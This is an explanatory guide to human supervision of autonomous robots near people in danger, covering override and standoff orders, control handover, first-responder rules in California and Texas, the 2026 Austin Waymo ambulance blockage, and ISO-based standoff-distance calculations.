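# Supervising autonomous robots near people in danger: standoff orders, manual override and communication

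## What on-the-loop supervision is and why a person in danger changes it

In on-the-loop supervision, a robot acts without asking for permission while a person, the supervisor, watches and can intervene. "Robot" here means any machine that senses its surroundings and chooses its own movements, including driverless cars, drones and uncrewed ships. The supervisor usually sits far away, sees the scene only through the robot's sensors and may have several robots to look after at once.

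The supervisor may have little to do for most of a shift. That changes when a robot comes close to someone who is hurt, trapped or drowning. The supervisor then has to choose between ordering the robot to keep away, stopping it, taking the controls and speaking through it, with only partial information and while the robot keeps acting.

### In, on and out of the loop

The "loop" is the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. A person in the loop has to approve before the machine acts. For example, a navigation app proposes a faster route and switches to it only if the driver accepts. With a person on the loop, the machine acts by itself and the person can step in, as when adaptive cruise control brakes and accelerates while the driver watches the road with a foot near the pedal. An airbag leaves people out of the loop because it inflates within milliseconds of a crash, too fast for anyone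 to intervene.

The vocabulary comes from debates on military autonomy. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robotic weapons into these three groups. A US Air Force colonel quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Keeping the Human Involved* used "on the loop" for a pilot in charge of a fleet of small drones instead of flying one aircraft. The Pentagon's current term is "operator-supervised". It covers weapons that pick and engage targets without further input but that an operator can override, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

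Human Rights Watch counted a weapon as fully autonomous, even with a human on the loop, if the supervision was so limited that the human was effectively out of the loop. The same qualification applies to civilian robots. An override button is weak evidence of supervision, because the supervisor also needs enough time and information to judge whether to press it.

Shipping regulators face the same question. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, which covers cargo ships. The Code is voluntary for now, and Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) reports that work on making it binding will follow a trial period. The Code defines "autonomous" systems as ones that determine their own control actions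 without human intervention, but it also requires human oversight. In the NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, lawyers see a contradiction between that definition and the oversight requirement.

In on-the-loop supervision, the ship acts without asking, under conditions fixed beforehand, and a person can still step in. In theory this removes most of the problem, but stepping in is harder in practice. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) wants crew and remote operators always able and prepared to take over from the autonomous functions "without risk to the outcome of the task", which is very hard for someone who was only watching a moment earlier.

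### From advice to manual control

An override is any human command that replaces what the robot would have done. IMO uses the word more narrowly, to mean taking over control. The table lists interventions from weakest to strongest, according to how much of the robot's own choice of movement they replace.

| Intervention | What the supervisor sends | What the robot still works out |
|---|---|---|
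| Advise | A fact or a new goal | Whether and how to change its plan |
| Hold | An order to come no closer | How to keep its position |
| Withdraw | An order to move away, to a distance or a place | The route |
| Stop | An order to cease moving | How to come to rest |
| Bounded request | A particular movement, such as "back two metres" | Whether the movement is within safety limits; it may shorten or refuse it |
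| Manual control | Continuous steering | Little or nothing |

Even the weakest kinds of intervention can matter a good deal. *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer, 2020) describes work with firefighters on a system of drones that search a river. When a drone finds someone in the water, its software compares the rescue boat's expected arrival with the time a second drone would need to bring a flotation device. A firefighter on the boat who corrects the arrival time gives no command, but the correction may change whether the second drone brings the device. This is remote assistance, in which a person sends advice or a new goal to a robot that still controls its own movements.

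Other systems give the supervisor stronger commands. In the European Union, autonomous farm and construction machines may have a supervisor who receives alerts and can stop and restart them, according to *The new Machinery Regulation is published* by CEMA, which represents the agricultural machinery industry. The strongest command is manual control. In *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration*, Barr, Levy and colleagues (2025) let the operator of a simulated search team fly a drone by hand when it seemed to be stuck.

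Strength in this sense is separate from risk. An order to stop is often the cautious choice for a car at a kerb, but not always for a ship or a spacecraft. A ship that stops its engines drifts with wind and current, so it may have to keep its propellers turning near a swimmer to hold its position. A spacecraft in orbit has no brakes, so if it cuts its thrust, it coasts along its existing path, which may lead to the station.

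Some commands take effect later or remain in force. A standoff order tells the robot to stay at least a stated distance from a person, or outside a stated area, until someone lifts the order. It works as a hold if the robot is already outside the limit and as a withdrawal if it is inside. A supervisor can also change what a robot may do on its own. Most drones fly home when the battery runs low, but Agrawal and colleagues discussed with the US Navy a man-overboard search drone that would instead stay if it had found someone and no other help was near. When its battery ran out, it would land on the water and float as a beacon. A human could turn the return flight back on.

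### How the delays add up

An intervention is a chain. The robot senses something, an alert travels to the supervisor, and the supervisor notices it, works out what is going on and decides. Then the command travels back and the robot responds. The total delay is a plain sum:

*total = sensing + alert transmission + noticing + understanding + deciding + command transmission + response*

Latency is the delay between an event at the robot and its display to the supervisor, or between a command and its arrival at the robot. Takeover time falls between these two delays and lasts from the alert until the supervisor understands the scene and gives a correct command.

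Suppose, for illustration, that a driverless car needs half a second to sense a problem and that latency is a quarter of a second each way. The supervisor takes two seconds to notice the alert, five to understand the situation and two to decide, so the command arrives ten seconds after the event. If the car is moving at walking pace, 1.4 metres per second, it has travelled 14 metres by then and has not started to brake. Halving the latency in both directions would save 35 centimetres, while halving the time needed to understand the situation would save 3.5 metres. At 50 km/h the car would travel about 140 metres in those ten seconds, so it has to prevent collisions at road speed without the supervisor.

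Real supervisors can be much slower than that. In a NASA study, *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting*, Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues put ten certified drone pilots each in charge of four simulated drones mapping a wildfire. In one scenario, a single drone's battery drained abnormally fast, and in the other, a change in the weather cut visibility for all four. The pilots could respond by choosing from a short menu of prepared commands, such as returning to base or landing at once.

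When the pilots had to spot trouble on their own displays, two of the ten acted on the battery fault and five acted on the weather. Those who acted gave their first command an average of 78 seconds after the battery fault began and 67 seconds after the weather event began. When an automated assistant tracked the risk, sent messages and recommended a response, all ten acted in both scenarios, and the average times fell to 43 and 34 seconds. The averages exclude pilots who never acted, so they make the performance of the pilots who worked alone look better than it was.

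In the weather scenario without the assistant, four pilots previewed a command before sending it. They took an average of 60 seconds to reach the preview and another 13 to send the order, so most of the delay went on noticing and understanding the event. Dulchinos and colleagues ran a small exploratory simulation and started the clock at the event, so these figures are longer than takeover time proper. However, the trials lasted only about 15 minutes and the pilots had just practised the commands, advantages that someone six hours into a quiet shift would not have.

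Under the later chapters of the Code for ships, printed in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*, the means of overriding a navigation system should be simple, independent of that system and able to give control immediately. Under another provision, the human should have "ample time and sufficient information" to grasp the situation. Neither provision specifies a number of seconds. A good switch shortens the last step of taking control, but the NASA pilots lost most of their time well before that step.

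The effect of a supervisor's delay depends on what the robot does in the meantime. In the search system that Barr and colleagues built, a drone that has high confidence that it has found someone stops, sends an alert and waits for the operator. If its confidence is low, it keeps scanning around the object, and the alert expires unless the operator looks or the evidence improves. The victim loses time while a robot waits for its supervisor, whereas a robot that keeps moving, like the creeping car, travels farther before the supervisor responds.

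Sometimes no command comes because the link has failed or the supervisor is busy elsewhere. The robot then needs a fallback state, a predefined condition that it enters when it can no longer operate as intended. A car might pull over, a drone might fly home, and a ship might hold its position. The IMO distinguishes this from a degraded state, in which one system is outside its design limits but the ship as a whole can keep operating. A ship entering a fallback state should notify its crew and remote operators, and its actions in that state should avoid harm to human life.

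### What changes when someone is in danger

Much of everyday robot safety relies on people getting out of the way. A horn, a flashing light or a spoken warning works if the listener can hear it, understand it and move. Someone in a river may be unconscious, caught in tree roots or pinned against an obstruction by the current; Agrawal and colleagues list all of these among the conditions their drones have to cope with. A flotation device dropped beside an unconscious person is no use, and someone sitting safely on a rock doesn't need one. The supervisor can infer very little from silence, because the person may be unconscious, may not have heard or may not speak the language.

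An action that is usually safe can also cause harm. Pulling over after a collision is sensible unless the person hit is under the car, as happened with a Cruise driverless car in San Francisco in 2023. Staying still can also be harmful, because a stationary car can pin someone or block the road for people coming to help, as in an incident with an ambulance in Austin in March 2026. A low-flying drone blows air down on the person below, but if it leaves, the rescuers may lose their only view. The supervisor therefore cannot simply choose the option with less movement, and has to know where the person is in relation to the robot and what is holding them there.

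The supervisor also cannot always just keep the ship away. Ships have a legal duty to assist people in distress, and the IMO keeps that duty in place for ships with nobody on board. The master, the person in command, needs a plan for giving help, and the rescue equipment must be safe to use without a crew. For an uncrewed ship, a standoff order can therefore be only part of the response. It keeps the hull and propellers clear of the swimmer while help arrives by other means.

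Firefighters and paramedics then arrive with their own chain of command, signals and habits about where vehicles stand and who approaches a casualty. They may never have encountered this kind of robot and may not know that anyone is watching through it. For fires on board a ship, IMO asks that outside responders be given the relevant information and a way to communicate with both the ship and its remote centre. That is a sensible minimum, and it implies that someone at the centre has time to talk to them while also supervising the ship.

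A person who cannot breathe or is bleeding heavily may have only a few minutes. Two NASA pilots took 78 seconds to respond to a failing battery, which would be a large share of that time, and the other eight pilots never responded.

### Four settings and the people in them

Four kinds of robot recur in what follows, because each strains a different part of the arrangement.

A driverless car works within metres of people and can stop quickly. Its weak point is its blind spots, especially beneath and close beside it.

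An uncrewed ship is slow to stop and may be far from any other help. Its master may be ashore but keeps overall responsibility for it at all times, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*.

A rescue drone differs from both because its job is to find the person and get near them, so the supervisor has to weigh keeping it at a distance against getting a better view or making a delivery.

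An uncrewed spacecraft approaching a crewed station is the most carefully planned of the four. Engineers set the holding points and escape manoeuvres long before launch. The astronauts cannot move out of the way, and no emergency help will come. They may also be able to order the spacecraft away, which would make them both supervisors and potential victims.

A supervisor also needs to distinguish between people in distress, rescuers and bystanders. IMO groups people in distress with ports, harbour pilots and visiting maintenance workers as "third parties", which works for a rule about communication but is too coarse for a supervisor. A person in distress is in danger and needs help, whether or not the robot caused the danger, and may be unable to move or reply. A rescuer is a firefighter, police officer, paramedic, lifeguard or other helper at the scene, who may deliberately approach the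 robot and expect it to obey. A bystander is nearby but neither needs nor gives help, and can usually move away when told.

People move between these roles. A bystander who jumps into the river becomes a rescuer, and a minute later may be a second person in distress. Software is bad at detecting such changes. Barr and colleagues cite earlier work in which detectors that did well on standard test images mistook rocks and tree limbs for people in the field and missed real victims. Their own system relies on the operator to confirm each find. Telling a tired swimmer from a drowning one is harder still, and the supervisor has to do it in the same seconds needed to notice, understand and decide.

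## Deciding who may give orders and how control passes between them

In an emergency, several people may give orders to the same robot within a minute. For example, a firefighter may wave a driverless car forward while a remote assistant tells it to wait and someone trapped underneath shouts for it to stay still. The company that runs the robot has to decide beforehand who may give which orders and whose orders take priority, and give each of those people a way to communicate with the robot. After a shooting in Austin in March 2026, police and firefighters had the authority to direct traffic, but several driverless cars did not respond to their hand signals.

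### Drawing up an authority table

An authority table lists the people who may deal with the robot and how much authority each has over it, from giving advice to taking manual control. When filling it in, it helps to ask what each person can see and what could go wrong if they are mistaken. Seniority is a poor guide to either. For example, a junior paramedic kneeling beside a car may see a trapped leg that a remote manager cannot.

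The following table is a starting point for a driverless car, and no regulator's rules match it exactly.

| Role | May order | Has to ask someone else for | Gives way to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor giving remote assistance | Advice, hold, withdraw, stop, bounded requests | Manual control | The rescuer at the scene and the person legally in charge |
| Remote driver | All of these, and manual control after a proper handover | Control of a car that a rescuer is driving | The rescuer at the scene and the person legally in charge |
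| Person legally in charge | Everything, including who holds control | Any movement close to a casualty whom rescuers are treating | The rescuer, on movement at the scene |
| Rescuer | Hold, withdraw, stop, and manual control at the car | A new task for the car away from the scene | The officer commanding the scene |
| Person in distress | Advice and a temporary hold | Any movement of the car | A rescuer or supervisor who has checked where the person is |

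Everyone in the table can make the car hold, but fewer people can make it move. A mistaken hold usually causes a delay, whereas a mistaken movement beside a trapped person can injure them again. However, a car that holds in the middle of a street may block an ambulance. Holds are also easy to abuse. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, reports that activists in San Francisco immobilised driverless cars in 2023 by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. The supervisor should therefore check any hold from an unidentified person at once, and the hold should lapse if the supervisor finds no one in danger.

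A rule such as "the more cautious order wins" doesn't settle every conflict, since people may disagree about which order is cautious. If a remote assistant clears the car to drive on and a firefighter tells it to stay, the car obeys the firefighter, who can see the street. If the firefighter wants the car out of the way but a voice from underneath it says "don't move", the car holds until someone has looked under it, and then the firefighter decides. If a police officer and a firefighter give opposite orders, the robot has no sensible way to choose. The table should name one post, the officer commanding the scene, and the supervisor should ask that officer.

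The entries depend on the robot. A rescuer on a boat can't climb into a drone, so that row lists a spoken request to the supervisor instead of manual control at the robot. Astronauts on a space station may need the power to send an approaching spacecraft away, rather than only hold it temporarily. They have trained for this and can watch the approach.

The table also has to list when the robot may refuse an order. In January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi in Austin illegally passed a school bus after a remote assistance agent wrongly told it that it could, according to a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator (The Texas Tribune, 2026). Waymo's agents advise the cars but don't steer them, and this car followed the advice even though doing so broke a rule that protects children.

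German law guards against this kind of error. Since a 2021 amendment, the Road Traffic Act has required a human "technical supervisor" (*Technische Aufsicht*) for driverless vehicles in approved areas. The supervisor must be able to deactivate the vehicle at any time and to approve manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes when it cannot continue within the traffic rules. The vehicle must check any manoeuvre the supervisor specifies. If the manoeuvre would endanger people, the vehicle must refuse it and bring itself to a minimal risk condition, the road-vehicle term for a safe fallback state.

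A check of this kind depends on the vehicle's sensors. If they miss a person under the car, the software will allow a movement that crushes that person, and if they mistake smoke for a wall, it will block a movement that would help. The rescuer in the driver's seat can get out and look, which is a reason to let the rescuer overrule the software but not to give the remote assistant that power.

### Who answers for the robot

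Existing rules differ most on who is legally in charge. Under IMO's Code, the person in charge at sea is always a human master, who may be ashore or on board and must have the means to intervene. Several masters may take turns during one voyage, but only one may be responsible at any moment. The master should receive the ship's alerts at all times and must approve the voyage plan before the navigation system uses it.

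Under the Code, the master should be on board if anyone else is. Read literally, this means that an uncrewed ship that picks up a swimmer also needs a master on board. The drafters may have had crew and technicians in mind, since under the Code's rescue chapter survivors are expected to communicate with the remote centre. A shipping company should settle the point in its own plan, so that it is not in dispute when a survivor asks the ship for instructions.

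The Code's chapters on override, remote operations and rescue give outside rescuers no power to command the ship. A lifeboat crew that wants it to turn or back away has to ask the master or the remote operators. This is reasonable for a large vessel whose momentum and cargo the lifeboat crew may not know, but it relies heavily on someone ashore answering the call.

Rescuers have a stronger position on Californian roads. In April 2026, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted rules that distinguish remote drivers from remote assistants. A remote driver performs some or all of the driving in real time. A remote assistant does not drive, but sends the car advice or new goals and can alert it that it needs to fall back to a minimal risk condition.

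According to the California State Assembly's paper, remote drivers and remote assistants must both be able to immobilise the car, bring it to a controlled stop and follow first responders' instructions. Both need a driving licence, but it can be a foreign one, so companies can place the work abroad. Companies must tell the DMV who their remote assistants are. If they use remote drivers, they must also specify which driving tasks those drivers may perform and in what circumstances.

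In California, a firefighter's instruction ranks above a remote employee's own judgement, at least on paper. In practice, a remote assistant can stop a car but, unlike a remote driver, cannot steer it out of an ambulance's path. If the car's software can't find a way out, the assistant may be unable to carry out an instruction to "move it". A company that employs only assistants should record this limit in its authority table and name the person who will move the car instead.

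Texas assigns responsibility for a driverless vehicle to a company or person rather than to a particular remote job. The "operator" of a commercial driverless vehicle is whoever causes the driving system to engage, according to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV) information sheet *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026). Under TxDMV's *Chapter 220. Automated Motor Vehicles* (2025), traffic citations go to the holder of the state authorisation, usually a company. An officer in the street therefore knows where to send a ticket but not which person can make the car move.

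### Passing control without a gap

A table of who may give orders does not cover the moment when control passes from one person to another. At that moment, both people may believe they are steering the robot, or each may believe the other is.

IMO's rules for remote operation of ships allow only one location to exercise control at a time, and require both the remote centre and the ship to show clearly which location has it. The stations handing over and taking control must be able to exchange all the necessary information, and the ship must stay under control throughout the transfer. Remote operators should also know which systems they can control.

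Software can enforce this by treating control as a single key. A routine handover might then take four steps:

1. The person who wants control asks for the key.
2. The current holder passes on the robot's position and movement, where any casualty is, and every order still in force.
3. The newcomer repeats the important points and accepts.
4. The key moves, and every display changes to show the new holder.

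The handover of control matters because an order can still be needed after the supervisor who gave it has left. If one supervisor tells a drone to stay 30 metres from a casualty and then goes off shift, that limit has to remain in force under the next supervisor. Otherwise, the next supervisor could unknowingly send the drone too close to the casualty.

The four-step handover is too slow if the current holder has fainted or the link has failed. Someone higher in the table then needs to take the key without consent. Under the IMO Code, transfers should also still work during a failure or emergency at the remote centre. But the Code also requires an immediate override, which leaves an incoming master no time for the briefing that should come first under the same Code.

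One way to reconcile the two is to let the newcomer immediately order the robot to hold its position, but require them to confirm where the casualty is before making it move.

Under another IMO provision, dedicated operators, including the master, should be able to take control when an emergency alarm sounds and keep it until the emergency is over. The provision does not specify who declares the emergency over. On a road, the obvious choice is the officer commanding the scene, because a remote supervisor may see an empty street and not know that paramedics are about to carry a patient across it.

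The person in control may also be an intruder. If an attacker compromises a ship's remote centre, the Code calls for a separate mechanism to cut off the centre's communications and control. The ship then enters a fallback state, or someone takes control from another place, possibly the ship itself. The centre is reconnected only after someone has confirmed that it is secure. The authority table needs the same exception, so that an order sent through a compromised station is rejected even if it comes from the most senior person.

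### Handing the robot to rescuers at the scene

Handing control to rescuers is harder, because the company has usually never met them and they have other work to do. California's rules give them a telephone line, a voice link at the car and access to manual override.

The telephone line has been required since 1 July 2026 and must operate whenever the company's cars are on public roads. Remote staff must answer within 30 seconds and know the car's situation, so a call centre that only takes messages does not qualify. The line suits a distant dispatcher or commander. The voice link is a two-way device that lets a rescuer near the car talk to the same kind of staff, also within 30 seconds. The California State Assembly's paper compares these requirements with the 53 minutes one dispatcher spent on hold during a San Francisco blackout in December 2025.

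Rescuers can also use the car's controls. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists access to manual override systems as a requirement. But the Assembly's paper refers to instructions for immobilising a car "when equipped with an override system", and requires remote staff to help rescuers use such a system if the car has one. The difference matters most for vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals, because a firefighter may find no manual controls in them.

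All this information goes into a first responder interaction plan, which companies in California have had to provide since 2018 and must now update every year. The 2026 version has to cover, among other things:

- how to recognise the car, approach it safely and tell whether it is driving itself
- the emergency telephone number and how to use the voice link
- how to immobilise the car, if it has an override system
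- where its electrical power comes from and how to disconnect it
- how to drive or remove it, alone or with the remote staff's help.

A good plan can be useless if the person at the car hasn't read it. Firefighters may encounter vehicles from several companies, each with its own doors, power supply and telephone number. A short guide is easier to use in an emergency than a full plan. The Texas Tribune reports that San Antonio gives its police and firefighters training and a quick-reference guide, which covers unresponsive cars, whom to call and how to redirect cars away from a scene.

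The 30-second limit covers only the time until somebody answers. Neither the Assembly's paper nor the DMV's release gives a deadline for staff to unlock the car, release its controls or get it moving once a rescuer has asked. A separate two-minute limit applies to sending cars out of an area that officials have closed, but it doesn't help when a car is stuck.

Handing back control also needs a rule. When a police officer parks a driverless car and walks away, the car must not drive off to its next passenger. IMO's related precaution for ships is that measures should prevent machinery from being started remotely or starting by itself while authorised people on board are operating or servicing it. A rescuer's control of a car should end only when the rescuer gives it up or the commander at the scene confirms that the car may go.

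### The Austin incident, minute by minute

On 1 March 2026 a gunman opened fire near a bar on West Sixth Street in Austin. Four people died, including the gunman, and 15 others were injured. One Waymo car blocked an ambulance heading to the scene, and several other Waymo cars obstructed ambulances a few streets away.

The fullest public record of the first blockage is a nearly two-minute bystander video. The timings below come from Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators*, which goes through the video, and from officials' testimony reported in The Austin Chronicle.

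| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1:58 am | The first emergency call comes in. |
| About 2:06 am | A Waymo attempting a U-turn stops across Nueces Street in front of an ambulance. |
| Video begins | The car is sideways in the road. Bystanders shout at it to go. |
| About 30 seconds in | A police officer arrives and scans a code on the car with a phone to reach Waymo's specialists. |
| About 1 minute in | The officer gets access and climbs into the front seat. |
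| Almost 2 minutes in | The officer, in contact with Waymo, has switched off the driving system and drives the car into a parking garage. |
| Some minutes later | Four or five Waymos hold up ambulances at Sixth and Guadalupe. They move after responders contact remote assistance. |

The clock times are less certain than the intervals. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin 6th Street shooting* puts the first call at around 1:40 am, and the Chronicle's time of 2:06 is based on an ambulance commander's estimate of "approximately eight minutes". Accounts also differ slightly on how the officer reached Waymo. Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026), written the day after the shooting, reports that the officer spoke to the company through the car's speaker system. The officer may well have used both the code and the speaker.

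The longest step in the video was the last one, disengaging the driving system and driving off, which took nearly a minute. Gaining access took about 30 seconds, and even an instant answer from Waymo would have removed only part of that. A quicker way to switch the car to manual driving could have saved more time.

The wait for someone with the authority to act may have been even longer. Waymo says the whole episode lasted under three minutes, so up to about a minute could have passed before the recording began. If so, the car would have blocked the road for around a minute and a half before the officer arrived. Bystanders wanted to move the car, and one suggested getting into it, but they had no recognised way to move it.

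Waymo's remote staff took part, but they only answer the driving system's requests with guidance and do not steer. In CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies*, Waymo said the car had immediately begun a U-turn to clear the way. The attempt left it sideways across the street. It then needed either a better plan from its own software or a person to drive it, and the officer took the wheel.

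At Sixth and Guadalupe, firefighters had set up a corridor for ambulances and, together with police, tried to wave the Waymos south. On 29 April, a fire battalion chief told a joint meeting of two city council committees that the firefighters and police had kept trying for several minutes, through several cycles of the traffic light, The Austin Chronicle reported.

The cars moved only after responders contacted remote assistance. The remote staff did solve the problem here, but the responders had already spent longer on hand signals than the officer on Nueces Street needed for the whole job.

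An Austin police lieutenant told the same meeting that since July 2023 driverless cars had followed traffic lights better than officers' directions. To control such a car, rescuers therefore have to call the company or get into the driver's seat, and they should know to try one of these early.

The blockage appears to have done little harm that night. The ambulance on Nueces Street took another route. The head of the local ambulance service told CBS News that crews had reached the scene within 57 seconds and that the service did not believe the blockage affected any patient's outcome. If the timings are right, other help reached the scene before the blocked ambulance. The same three minutes could have mattered much more if fewer ambulances had been nearby.

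### What Texas changed

Since 28 May 2026, companies that run driverless vehicles commercially in Texas have needed a state authorisation. They must also file a first responder interaction plan with the Texas Department of Public Safety. Their vehicles must carry a device that records data for use after a collision and be able to comply with traffic law. The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles handles authorisations, while state and local police enforce the law on the road, according to its *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026).

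In its 2025 comments on the draft rules, before the shooting, Austin also wanted companies to train local responders before putting cars on the road, and wanted local departments to see the interaction plans. It recommended a 24-hour emergency contact to help set up zones that driverless cars must avoid. TxDMV replied that it had no authority to make rules on any of this. It gave a similar answer when Dallas asked for a common standard for interaction plans, because that power belongs to the state's Public Safety Commission.

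Texas has barred cities from regulating driverless vehicles since 2017, so the city had to rely on cooperation. Officials testified that Waymo's exclusion zone on the night of the shooting came late and was much smaller than the city expected.

The state's power to intervene afterwards is also narrow. TxDMV may act against an authorised company only if a vehicle operates in a way that could cause serious bodily injury, including injury that creates a substantial risk of death. A car that blocks an ambulance could meet that test, but the department would find this hard to show if the ambulance service believes that no patient was harmed.

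Police can still issue citations, but these are a poor substitute for orders. Austin's school district issued Waymo 25 citations for passing school buses between August 2025 and early March 2026. The company paid every one on time, a district police official told The Texas Tribune, but the violations continued. In California, officers can send a company a notice of noncompliance, which the company must pass to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. According to the California State Assembly's paper, however, the notice carries no specified penalty.

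### Who should have to move the car

On 2 March, the day after the shooting, San Francisco officials held a hearing on the December blackout, when Waymos had stopped at dark traffic lights across the city. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's Department of Emergency Management, testified that police and other responders were having to move the cars themselves. According to Futurism, she said responders were becoming "a default roadside assistance", which her department considered untenable. Carroll counted at least four intersections where police had helped clear Waymos during the blackout by calling the company, calling a tow truck or driving the cars away.

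A Waymo representative told the hearing that the company had helped train 1,000 of the city's first responders through an online programme. Bilal Mahmood, one of the city's supervisors (its elected legislators), was not satisfied, because he thought the training was meant to make responders better at a job that should be Waymo's.

Waymo replied in a statement to the news site SFGATE that first responders had asked for the ability to move its cars. The company said it does not want this to become the default and tries to limit its use, preferring that the car leave the traffic lane by itself.

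Both accounts can be true, because responders may want to be able to move a driverless car without wanting that to become their job. Jay Blazek Crossley, who directs a Texas transport safety group, pointed out that the system that let the Austin officer on Nueces Street get in and move the car did not exist four years earlier. Without it, the officer would have had to wait for Waymo or a tow truck, so removing the override to spare responders the work would leave them worse off.

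The officials' complaint is stronger when many cars stop at once. One officer can move one car in about 90 seconds, but a row of five needs either five officers or several trips, when those officers should be treating or protecting casualties. Waymo's statement also sets no limit beyond "as much as possible", so a city cannot tell whether the company is keeping its promise.

The company could take on more of the work, but its remote assistants do not steer the cars. It would need remote drivers, where the connection allows safe driving, or its own crews close enough to arrive in minutes. In March 2026, about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. That may be enough to help the occasional car through roadworks, but it leaves few assistants to spare when a disaster strands dozens of cars.

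Waymo has discussed the March incident with officials mostly in private. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the company told council members it would not attend the April meeting, and later said it had given a detailed, confidential overview that included planned improvements to its emergency procedures. Confidentiality may help a company be frank about its mistakes, but it also prevents fire departments in other cities from learning from them.

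In June, *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* (DeLatte, 2026) described body camera video of a Dallas County deputy constable who had to drive an empty Waymo out of the way of emergency crews after a fatal gas explosion. In March, Dallas officials were still working out how to deal with driverless cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, then identified a pattern of driverless cars interfering with first responders and demanded a solution from their makers, according to *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* (Moon, 2026).

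A workable arrangement would let a rescuer take control of the car at any time without giving a reason, while the company remains responsible for trying to move it first. California's new reports on immobilised vehicles could show whether companies try. They record how many minutes a car stood still before a person drove it away, what the company had tried by then, and whether the car was blocking an emergency vehicle. If the entry for the company's attempts is often blank, Carroll's description is accurate.

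## Setting a standoff distance and giving the standoff order

A company has to decide how far away a robot must stay, as well as who may order it to keep away. The distance needed to protect someone depends on the robot's speed, its brakes and the time an order takes to have any effect. Under pressure, a supervisor is likely to pick a round number such as 10 or 50 metres, but factory engineers already have a formula for calculating the distance.

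### The formula from factory safety

Many factory machines stand behind a light curtain, a row of beams that stops the machine when someone walks through it. The curtain has to be far enough away for the moving parts to come to rest before the person reaches them. The standard for that distance is ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), which engineers know by its number, ISO 13855. (ISO is the International Organization for Standardization.) According to Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, the basic calculation is:

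*S = (K × T) + D + Z*

S is the separation distance. K is the person's approach speed, which the standard sets at 1.6 metres per second for walking and 2 for a reaching hand. T is the total time from detection until the machine is safe. D is how far a hand or body can get past the sensor before the sensor reacts, and Z covers factors such as measurement error and weakening brakes.

This version suits a machine that stays in one place. The 2024 edition added a calculation for mobile machines, which includes the distance the machine travels before it stops. ISO/TS 15066 already had a similar sum for robot arms used beside workers. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) lists its six terms. Three cover how far the person moves, how far the robot travels while it reacts and how far it travels while it stops. The other three allow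 for reach past the sensor and for uncertainty about the positions of the person and the robot.

For a supervisor's purposes, those three allowances can go into a single margin:

*distance = robot's travel during the delay + braking distance + person's movement meanwhile + margin*

"Meanwhile" covers both the delay and the braking, because the person keeps moving until the robot has stopped.

The distance is very short for a small robot arm. The same paper assumes a hand moving at 0.8 metres per second towards an arm moving at 0.3, with a reaction time of 0.08 seconds and a stopping time of 0.15. With its allowances for sensing, the distance is about 35 centimetres if the arm slows evenly.

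The formula for robot arms has since moved into a full standard, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the second part of ISO 10218. The standard includes most of ISO/TS 15066 and puts the separation distance in an annex that anyone claiming to meet the standard has to follow. Even a large distance may not protect people if the stop command fails, and *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), which compares the old and new editions, finds that the new one ties the distance more explicitly to the reliability of the stopping function.

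Neither standard covers a rescue craft. ISO 10218 deals with workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and Standards New Zealand's *ISO 10218-2:2025* lists underwater, airborne and space robots among those outside its scope. ISO 13855 covers people aged 14 and over who walk or reach towards a machine, but not running, jumping or falling. A child who runs into the road is outside both the age and movement limits. The calculation still works outside a factory because it uses only speeds and times, but the designer has to choose a speed for the person and justify it.

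### A rescue craft and a swimmer

Suppose an uncrewed rescue craft is heading for a swimmer at 3 metres per second, about 11 km/h, and can slow down by 0.5 metres per second every second. The swimmer is drifting towards it at 0.5 metres per second. The designer wants 3 metres of clear water between them when the craft stops.

Braking takes 3 ÷ 0.5 = 6 seconds and covers 3² ÷ (2 × 0.5) = 9 metres. The table compares an automatic stop, which begins half a second after the craft detects the swimmer, with a supervisor-ordered stop, which begins after 4.5 seconds.

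| Part of the distance | Automatic stop (0.5 s) | Supervisor's stop (4.5 s) |
|---|---|---|
| Craft's travel during the delay | 1.5 m | 13.5 m |
| Braking distance | 9 m | 9 m |
| Swimmer's drift during delay and braking | 3.25 m | 5.25 m |
| Margin | 3 m | 3 m |
| Total | 16.75 m | 30.75 m |

ISO's formula for moving machines gives the same totals if the craft keeps a steady speed until it brakes. In this example, the distance is 15 metres plus 3.5 metres for every second of delay.

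If the designer allows 17 metres and then relies on the supervisor, the craft will be about a metre from the swimmer when it starts to brake and will hit the swimmer at nearly full speed.

A supervisor who gets a stop order through in 4.5 seconds is also very fast. The ten-second delay calculated earlier for a driverless car would require a standoff distance of 50 metres here. The NASA drone pilots' best average, 34 seconds with an automated assistant, would require 134 metres. At that range a swimmer's head may be only a few pixels on the supervisor's screen.

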